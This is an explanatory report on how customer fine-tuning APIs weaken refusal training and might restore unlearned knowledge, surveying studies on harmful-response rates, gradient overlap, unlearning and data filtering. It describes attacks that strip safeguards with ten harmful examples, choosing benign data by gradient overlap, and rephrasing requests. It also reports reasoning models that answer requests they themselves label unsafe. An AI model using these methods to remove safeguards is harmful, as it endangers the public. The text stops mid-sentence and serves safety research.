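# Customer fine-tuning APIs and the return of capabilities a provider removed

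## Fine-tuning services and the ways a provider removes a capability

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples. Several AI companies sell this as a service through a fine-tuning API (an application programming interface, which lets one company's software send requests to another's). The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains its model on them, and the customer sends questions to the resulting model, which stays on the provider's computers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened such a service for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023, and thousands of organisations have used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

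Before releasing a model, a provider usually trains it to decline dangerous requests, and some providers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. A customer's training can undo this work, sometimes even when the examples look harmless and the customer only wants a better product. Whether it does depends on what the tuning changes in the model and what the provider did to the model beforehand. The *base model* is the provider's model before the customer's training, and the *tuned model* is the model after it.

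### One job, from upload to use

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, works through a typical job in which an invented firm, Good Vibes Corp, wants its customer-support assistant to sound upbeat and friendly. The example starts with ten ordinary questions about late parcels, returns and warranties. A language model expands these to 500 and writes two answers to each, one bubbly and one curt. The firm trains on 400 of the pairs, uses 50 to monitor the training and holds back 50 for a test. Before any training, a second model grades the base model's answers to the test questions for warmth on a scale from 0 to 4, and they average 2.525. *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry* (AliciaFrame, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that a real company, Decagon AI, tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for its customer-service agents and got more accurate answers with less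 delay.

The customer uploads the file, names a base model and picks a training method. The provider then screens the data. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the company's automated screening begins when the customer starts a job, not at upload. Microsoft, which sells tuning of OpenAI's models and several others through its Foundry platform, stops a job if it finds content above a set severity in categories such as violence and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

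Training takes minutes or hours. The Good Vibes job goes through its 400 pairs twice in batches of eight, making 100 small updates to the model. OpenAI then tests the trained model's behaviour in 13 categories of harm and blocks it from use if too many answers in any one category fail, as the company explains in *Direct preference optimization*.

If the tuned model passes, the customer receives a name for it and sends it requests as before. In the Good Vibes example, the average warmth score rises by 0.45. When a shopper asks about switching to faster delivery, the base model replies that this depends on the store's policies, while the tuned model offers to help and asks for the order number. OpenAI also lets a customer start a new training job from an earlier tuned model.

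The firm didn't measure safety. Its grader scored the warmth of answers to questions about parcels, so only the provider's test could have shown whether the tuned model had also become more willing to answer dangerous requests.

### Weights, loss and a gradient step

A language model consists of a set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of calculations that uses them to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A model's facts, manners and refusals all arise from the weights in combination, and no single weight stands for a fact or a rule.

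To train a model, one needs a measure of how badly it is doing, and this is the loss. When the training examples are model answers to copy, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the example. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and certainty gives zero. The training software averages this over a batch of examples. It then works out, for every weight it may change, how the loss would respond if that weight rose slightly. The list of these responses is the gradient. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

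new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights. The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each update, and an epoch is one pass through the training file. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* suggests learning rates between 0.02 and 0.2 times the rate used in the original training, so each update is small.

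The loss measures only how well the model fits the customer's examples. Suppose a change to the weights makes the answers friendlier but also makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If the customer's file contains no dangerous requests, the loss reflects only the friendlier answers, and training makes the change. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals without targeting them, because nothing in the procedure protects them.

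### Three training methods and a small add-on

The most common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI requires at least ten examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises customers to start with 50 good ones. Microsoft also requires at least ten, but considers that too few to noticeably affect the model's responses. OpenAI's service closes to new jobs on 6 January 2027, according to the company's *Deprecations* page.

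Good Vibes used preference tuning, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which suits cases where no single answer is correct. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The loss compares each answer's probability under the tuned model with its probability under the base model, and it falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the tuned model keeps to its earlier behaviour, with higher values keeping it closer. Good Vibes used 0.1, near the bottom of the range. OpenAI advises customers to run supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred answers first, then apply preference tuning to the resulting model.

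In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program or another model that scores each answer. For every prompt, the platform samples several answers, has the grader score them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's example, a company wants a model to fill in security questionnaires. Half of the score depends on whether the model picks the right verdict among "yes", "no" and "needs review", and half on another model's rating of the explanation. Because the grader largely determines what the model learns, a provider that wants to know what a job teaches has to inspect the grader as well as the prompts. OpenAI offered this method only on its o4-mini model, which it scheduled for shutdown in October 2026, whereas Microsoft (2026) was still adding grader models in April.

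OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning for emphasising knowledge that the model already has, and advises against using it to add entirely new knowledge. It also warns that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate at a task, since there are no good answers to reinforce. This advice concerns ordinary business tasks, but it suggests that tuning is far better at bringing back what the weights still hold than at adding something new.

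Providers can do any of this without changing all the weights. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, describes a way to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. For each grid W that is adapted, the method trains two thin grids, B and A, and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the add-on has 65,536 entries, or one for every 256 in W. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. Microsoft uses it for the tuning jobs on its platform.

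A small add-on can override a model's refusals even when the original weights are frozen, because the tuned model's behaviour comes from the sum of the two. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a study of how to preserve refusals during tuning, found that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety behaviour of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

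### Four ways to withhold a capability

A provider that doesn't want its model to help with, say, biological weapons can intervene at different points, and the choice affects what remains in the weights.

The usual approach is refusal training, in which the provider trains the finished model to decline certain requests. This makes the model less likely to use its knowledge when asked but leaves the knowledge in place. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) studied fine-tuning in general, using artificial tasks with known rules. It found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them appear to have changed. Further training on a task that needs a wrapped capability revived it within a few gradient steps. If refusal training in large commercial models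 works the same way, a customer's fine-tuning job acts on the wrapper. Results from artificial tasks can't establish this alone, but they fit what later studies found in real models.

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself from the model. One family of methods trains the model to raise its loss on the unwanted material, where ordinary training would lower it. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal calculations on harmful prompts and leaves them alone on harmless ones. A third trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal precisely. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed that fact if the weights would not be predictably different in a world where the year was 1949. In information theory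 terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. The methods they tested mostly just stopped the model from stating the facts, which is a much weaker result. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and similarly concluded that they tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model well beyond the targeted knowledge.

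A provider that filters pretraining data removes the material from the original training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. The models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but scored no better than chance on one form of the biology test. To the extent that the filter caught everything, such a model has no hidden knowledge for a customer's fine-tuning to uncover. It can still read and reason, and O'Brien and colleagues found that it could answer dangerous-biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Deeb and Roger had dismissed filtering as impractical because of the size of the data and the need to repeat pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues put the filtering at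 under 1% of the computation for training, which answers the objection about size, but a provider would still have to repeat pretraining to apply the method to an existing model.

Filters outside the model leave its weights unchanged. The provider runs separate classifiers over the customer's requests and the model's answers and blocks what they flag. Microsoft has classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* mentions safety classifiers and cybersecurity checks among the company's own safeguards. A customer's training does not alter these filters, which is a considerable advantage over safeguards built into the model. If the provider also applies them to tuned models, they can still block requests and answers when training has weakened the model's own safeguards. But they catch only what their categories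 cover and their classifiers recognise, and the model keeps the underlying capabilities.

### Willingness and knowledge

A removed capability can therefore return in two ways. Refusal training leaves the facts in the model, so a tuning job can restore the capability by weakening the refusals. After unlearning or filtering, the model cannot produce the facts even when it does not refuse, so a tuning job has to either uncover facts that unlearning only hid or train the model on them.

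Willingness is the easier of the two to measure. A tester sends the model a set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether each reply is unsafe. The harmful-response rate is the share of replies judged unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines safety by this rate, which it calls the "attack success rate", and assumes it is close to zero in a model that has just finished safety training.

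WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice biology test commonly used as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

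Neither kind of test can replace the other. The harmful-response rate may be high for a model that tries to help with dangerous requests but gets the chemistry wrong, and it is zero for a model that refuses everything, even though that model may know a great deal. Ordinary questioning can also miss knowledge that unlearning has hidden, so Deeb and Roger added a training step to their test. They divided a set of unlearned facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group would not help anyone guess the other. They then retrained the model on the first group and asked about the second. Any improvement on the second group had to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. A model can therefore appear to lack knowledge in the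 provider's tests and recover most of it after one training run.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the distinction also determines which remedies can work. Other researchers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data, and their models were sometimes less resistant to manipulative prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity and readiness to comply with harmful requests are propensities, which need no precise information and can emerge from almost any data, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. They offer this explanation as speculation, but it would reconcile results that otherwise seem to contradict each other.

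Most of the published evidence on fine-tuning concerns a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. Researchers tune a model, often on harmless data, and report how many more of these requests it answers. The best evidence on knowledge comes from open-weight models and models that researchers trained themselves, where they have full access to the weights. Deeb and Roger, for example, worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. If a commercial model gives more harmful responses after tuning, that shows its refusals have weakened, but not that it has regained knowledge its provider removed.

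### Two kinds of customer

Some customers weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. In *RefusalGuard*, training on school mathematics reduced safety substantially even though the data contained nothing harmful, but the loss was smaller than after training on harmful examples. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes the opposite effect, warning that a tuned model will probably refuse too often if 60% of the answers in the training file say "I cannot answer this" when only 5% should say so in use. Ordinary business data can therefore change how readily a model refuses, and a file of cheerful support answers contains few refusals or none.

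Fine-tuning can also restore suppressed knowledge by accident. O'Brien and colleagues suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology in already trained models using circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of such material. When they then tuned these models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular focus on biology, the suppression quickly stopped working. The scores of the models with filtered training data did not change.

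Other customers want to remove the safeguards. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment in which researchers acted as such a customer and overrode many of the safeguards in two models with ten openly harmful examples. They tuned one of the models through OpenAI's service. The tuned models then complied with kinds of harmful request that the examples did not cover, and the researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint and exposed behaviour that was already there. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's remark that ten examples are too few to influence a model noticeably. Perhaps ten are too few to teach a house style, but refusals are easier to change.

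Customers who undo a model's safety training by accident call for different checks from those who do it deliberately. Toxicity detectors can find openly harmful examples in a training file, but they find nothing in the accidental customer's file, a problem that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) stresses in its account of earlier work. Testing the tuned model is more useful for that customer, who has every reason to fix a support assistant that has begun answering dangerous questions. A deliberate customer wants to keep the harmful behavior and can adapt to whatever the provider looks for. The Stanford brief also reports on training data that did not look openly harmful and passed content moderation. The model's knowledge matters most with deliberate customers, because a model willing to help with a weapon is dangerous in proportion to what it knows, and refusal training removes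 none of that knowledge.

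## How much safety behaviour is lost in fine-tuning

The experiment with ten harmful examples comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, one of the first studies of customer fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues published it in October 2023, two months after OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5. They used that service to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and also tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Both models had already received extensive refusal training.

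To measure the effect, the researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit, such as malware, fraud and political campaigning. GPT-4 used the usage policy and a rubric to score each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Each model had the same system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) in training and in the test, so a change of instructions can't explain the results.

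### Harmful examples and ordinary ones

In one set of runs, the training files held 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each with an answer that complied. Training lasted five epochs, and none of these requests appeared in the test. With ten examples, fine-tuning through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20, and fine-tuning Llama took only five gradient steps.

Another set of experiments used ordinary data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Researchers often use them to stand in for a well-meaning customer's file. The researchers trained each model on them for one epoch, using the officially recommended settings for Llama.

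| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

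Ordinary data did much less damage than harmful data, but GPT-3.5 Turbo tuned on Alpaca still gave the worst grade of answer to almost a third of the harmful requests. A third ordinary dataset, which teaches Llama to discuss images, raised Llama's rate of such answers from 0% to 18.8%. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the weaker categories in both models and on every ordinary dataset, so a spot check on other topics could miss much of the loss.

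### Newer models on ordinary data

Later studies repeated these runs on newer models, with mixed results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds and tested it on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The harmful-response rate rose substantially in every combination, but it also varied with the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model answered between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

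Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and on average the tuned models answered fewer unsafe requests than the base model. This is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 experiment on a commercial service, and it had the opposite result. It doesn't show that the newer model resists tuning, because an outsider can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the service. The job's log recorded a safety evaluation before OpenAI enabled the tuned model, and the team suspects that the company had added further safeguards during training or use. Some of the tuned models' answers were also more offensive than anything from the base model.

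*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) followed Qi and colleagues' set-up, fine-tuning models on Dolly for one epoch, and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 1. After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300, and two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, scored 0.204 and 0.224. Each score was substantially higher than the untuned model's. The scores aren't shares of requests, so they can't be compared with the 12.1% for Llama 2, but they show that the problem persisted after the 2023 models.

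Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) reported the smallest losses, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argued that earlier researchers chose training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a real customer keeps whichever version does the job best. So they tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, tried several settings for each, and kept the version with the highest accuracy. Their safety test had 1,840 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as harmful.

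| Model | Before tuning | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Yes/no reading questions | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

The two large figures in the last column are mostly due to errors by the judge, as explained below. Of the twelve results in the other three task columns, five are lower than the starting rate and only one is more than three points higher. Qwen3-4B, initially the least safe of the four models, became much safer.

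Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, saw substantial losses when they tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on seven narrow tasks. Even with 1% of randomly chosen safety examples mixed into the training data, the Llama model's harmful-response rate averaged 59.23% across the seven. Fraser and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who work at the same Canadian institute, both tuned Llama-3.2-1B but got very different results, using different data, settings and judges. Newer models do not reliably lose less safety behaviour, and the differences between studies are larger than any trend over time.

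Most of this evidence comes from small models. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, none of the fine-tuned models with a stated size has more than 32 billion parameters, and none is a current flagship.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement fine-tuning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often make one by further training a chat model on worked solutions in mathematics or code, which are ordinarily considered harmless data. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared open-weight reasoning models with the models they were made from, using 313 harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models gave them to between 60% and 95%. One series of reasoning models, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems.

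Part of that gap reflects a lenient definition of harm. Both studies had a judge score answers from 1 to 5, but Yong and Bach set the threshold for harm at 2, while Qi and colleagues counted only fives. The loss is still large under a stricter definition. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the 32-billion-weight version of s1.1 using a classifier instructed to count only unambiguous cases. In the largest test, 1,000 requests from BeaverTails, s1.1 gave harmful answers to 50.3%, compared with 9.9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from.

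Cho and colleagues mainly tested whether reinforcement learning does less damage to safety behaviour than supervised fine-tuning. In their reinforcement learning setup, a program gave each answer a reward of one if it was correct and zero otherwise, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This is close to what a customer gets from reinforcement fine-tuning with a simple grader. Across five sets of harmful requests, the harmful-response rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning.

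The average fall is less reassuring than it looks. Some of the starting models had no instruction tuning and answered harmful requests freely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests before reinforcement learning and 38.0% after one version of it. A provider's customers start from models that already refuse, and for those the picture is different:

| Starting model and task | BeaverTails rate before | After reinforcement learning |
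|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

All three rose, although on the four smaller sets of requests there were both increases and decreases. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because the supervised models were existing reasoning models that other teams had trained on other data. Some of the models that Yong and Bach list as having large safety losses had only reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks probably reduces safety less than supervised training on long worked solutions, but it still causes some loss, and nobody in these studies measured its effect on a commercial service.

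Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, separated the effect of training from the effect of reasoning by using Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the harmful-response rate at all four sizes they tested: from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion weights, 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion, and 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion, though the last increase was not statistically significant. When a reasoning model is compared with a chat model, part of the apparent damage from training may therefore come from the reasoning itself.

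They also measured VibeThinker-3B, a more recent reasoning model that its developers built from Qwen2.5-3B. It gave harmful final answers 16.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. Yong and Bach found a far larger loss of safety behaviour, but with different requests and a different judge.

A developer's own later training can have similar effects. Latif and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open-weight model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On one safety test, AILuminate, the standard chat version gave harmful answers to 4.8% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and to 9.8% after the preference tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. The preference tuning also raised the rate in the reasoning version.

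### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The learning rate has the clearest effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised it tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, the loss of safety grew substantially in all three models and on most tasks. Accuracy on the customer's task generally improved too, so a customer who tries several settings and keeps the most accurate result may choose a less safe model without knowing it. An earlier study had concluded that ordinary customers were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues think it reached that conclusion because it used low learning rates and models with stronger safety training. Qi and colleagues also found greater safety loss with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

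Results conflict on whether more epochs of fine-tuning make a model less safe. Qi and colleagues found that more epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily do so, and suggested that an overtrained model may become bad at answering any request, including harmful ones. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, the rate of harmful answers kept rising or stayed at its new level. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, it generally rose for the first two epochs and then fell, often to about where it had started, a pattern they could not explain. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same data depending on whether training stopped after one epoch or five.

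The number of examples matters more in some cases than in others. Going from 10 to 50 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers by 30 points but made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had already lost nearly all its refusals. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a model on school mathematics with a fixed 20% of harmful examples mixed in. Larger files made the model better at mathematics but more harmful. Since the number of harmful examples grew with the file, this doesn't show what a larger file of purely harmless data would do.

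The answers in the training data also affect how much safety is lost. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written before tuning. Training on these reduced safety far less than training on the original answers, and one epoch on the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. So the loss depends on how far the examples move the model from what it would have said anyway, and little of it comes from training itself.

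Adding examples of refusals to the training file reduces the loss, up to a point. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after tuning dropped from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, still four times the rate before tuning. The choice of examples seems to matter more than the number. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, replacing the random 1% of safety examples with ones that targeted the model's weak spots lowered the average rate from 59.23% to 13.70%.

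The same tuned model can look safe or unsafe depending on how the tester prompts it. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each request. It proposed training without a safety instruction and adding one only when the model is in use, which Latif and colleagues describe as "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". A provider that tests a tuned model with its own safety instruction may therefore get a better result than the customer will see without it. The wording of requests has an even larger effect. Latif and colleagues tried 20 ways of rephrasing requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the share it fulfilled rose from 13.1% with the original wording to 91.5% with the most effective style. Sampling settings have a less consistent effect. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, more random word choice raised the average rate for the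 Llama models but not for Mistral.

### What the judges count as harm

A harmful-response rate depends on how the judge scores answers, and a judge that counts vague or half-hearted compliance as harm will inflate it. This can't have inflated the rates much in Qi and colleagues' study, which counted only answers with the top score of 5. The average scores also suggest that few answers complied only partly. After tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mean score of 2.47, with 31.8% of answers at 5. The remaining answers must then have averaged about 1.3, close to the minimum, so the model mostly either declined or complied fully.

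SORRY-Bench's judge instead checks whether the reply fulfils the request. It agrees well with human raters, but a reply that it counts as fulfilment can still be harmless. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user wants insults to use on a relative at dinner. The tuned Llama model replied with a rambling prediction that the economy would be a disaster, while the tuned Mistral model listed actual insults. The judge marked the request as fulfilled in both cases. When the team scored the hate-speech answers for toxicity, they found that tuning had clearly made Mistral's answers more toxic but had changed the toxicity of Llama's much less, even though Llama fulfilled more requests than before tuning.

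Judges also misclassify answers that make no sense. After multiple-choice training, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Qwen models replied with a single letter even to harmful questions. Llama Guard marked many of these letters as unsafe, which largely accounts for the 48.7% and 35.8% in the table above. The researchers recommend measuring coherence alongside any safety score.

Counting missing answers as refusals can make a model seem safer than it is. In one of Latif and colleagues' tests, VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the requests, and 18.3% of those answers were harmful. Counting the unfinished responses as refusals would have lowered the harmful rate to 11.7%.

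The choice of test questions can reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell well below its starting value on SORRY-Bench but rose above it on a set of questions from BeaverTails. The same judge scored both sets of answers.

Some of the harmful requests that a tuned model answers are ones it would have answered before tuning. On the test that Zhang and colleagues used, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 answered 65.5% of harmful requests before any tuning, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. A final rate of 70% would be a large loss of safety behaviour for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 but a small one for Mistral. The effect of tuning is the difference between the base and tuned models' rates on the same requests, and readers can learn little about it from a study that gives only the final rate.

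It is much harder to establish whether the answers would help anyone do harm, because the judges only read them and nobody tries them out. Fraser and colleagues ask whether code for a cyberattack does any real harm if it is incomplete or doesn't work, and they recommend testing both how willing a model is and how much dangerous information it can provide. The distinction matters a great deal for weapons or malware, but hardly at all for insults, threats or propaganda, which almost any fluent model can write. A single rate across all categories hides it.

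### Why a higher rate is not returned knowledge

These studies began with models that could already produce the harmful material, or something like it, but mostly refused to. None began with a model that had undergone unlearning. When GPT-3.5 Turbo starts to answer questions about fraud after fine-tuning on Alpaca, it could most likely have produced the answers before, since Alpaca is a collection of ordinary instructions that doesn't teach fraud.

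Measurements inside the models fit this reading. *DataShield* (2026) examined a model's internal activity before and after tuning on harmless data and found that it still separated harmful requests clearly from harmless ones, but its tendency to comply had grown. Yong and Bach's reasoning models answered most of the harmful requests, yet labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked.

To show that fine-tuning has restored removed knowledge, a researcher has to start with a model that lacks it. The model must fail a factual test before tuning, with refusal ruled out as the cause, and pass the same test afterwards. Multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP-Bio work better for this than open requests for help, because they are scored on correct answers. A judge that can't tell good biology from bad will count confident mistakes in open-ended answers as harmful.

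## Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

A fine-tuning file of school mathematics contains nothing about refusing requests. If training on it makes a model answer more harmful requests, the training must have changed weights that refusals also depend on.

### One training step and its side effect

A set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies, can be used to test whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. A base model that refuses gives these answers a low probability, so its loss on them is high. The customer never trains on them. If the loss on them still falls during fine-tuning, the model has become more likely to comply.

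Write g_c for the gradient of the customer's own loss, g_h for the gradient of the loss on harmful compliance, and η for the learning rate. A gradient step changes the weights by −η g_c. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly that loss's gradient times the change in the weights, entry by entry, added up. For the loss on harmful compliance this gives

change in loss ≈ −η (g_c · g_h)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

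Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_c = (0.6, 0.8), g_h = (0.8, −0.1) and η = 0.1. The dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.40, so one training step lowers the loss on harmful compliance by 0.04. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the compliant answer becomes about 4% more likely, although no training example was harmful. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the loss would fall by 4, and the probability of a compliant answer could rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 18. Real gradients change during training, but the example shows how small side effects can add up.

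If the product is negative, the same step makes the model safer. This may be why some of the tuned models in the previous section refused more than before. Nguyen and colleagues split the product for a batch of harmless examples into a sum over their tokens. A token adds more to the sum when the model predicted it badly and when the model processes it similarly to the harmful answer.

The product would usually be close to zero if the customer's update pointed in a random direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked through this case in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If refusals depended on 100 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, on average only one part in 70 million of the update's squared length would lie in those directions, and refusals would survive almost any harmless job. They often don't, so the customer's gradient must have something in common with the gradient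 of compliance. Researchers disagree about what that is.

### How well the overlap predicts damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradient overlap to test whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. They tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The harmful-response rate was 13.0% after tuning on random examples from Alpaca and 66.5% after tuning on the examples with the highest gradient overlap. The latter rate was about the same as after tuning on 100 openly harmful examples.

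When He and colleagues ranked examples only by their overlap with harmful answers (g_c · g_h), the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than the highest-ranked, 53.1% against 46.6%. The ranking worked only after they also accounted for overlap with refusals of the same requests, and the lowest-ranked examples then gave 3.8%. They suspect confounding factors in the simpler measure. A plausible reason is that the model has to choose between complying and refusing, so a training step that makes both more likely may not change the choice.

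Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested the effect of removing examples. They took Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They trained three small models on the rest and attacked each with harmful requests plus text optimised to break its refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. Removing the 20% that another model judged least safe from the text made almost no difference. The gradients therefore carry information that the wording doesn't, but most of the successful attacks still worked, so the removed examples can account for only part of the weakness.

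*When Safety Routing Breaks* is more sceptical, concluding that overlap affects how bad the damage is but that ordinary drift of the weights is enough to cause it. Tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples with low overlap raised its harmful-response rate from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. However, this test ranked examples by overlap with harmful answers alone, the measure that had already failed for He and colleagues, and the result is almost identical to their 53.1%. A second way of choosing low-overlap examples didn't prevent the damage either, so the conclusion may still be right. The training was also harsh enough to lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

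Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how an update with no initial overlap could still do harm. The formula describes one small step, and the gradient changes as the weights move. If g is the customer's gradient at the start and H describes how it changes from place to place, the weights after training for a time t have moved by about

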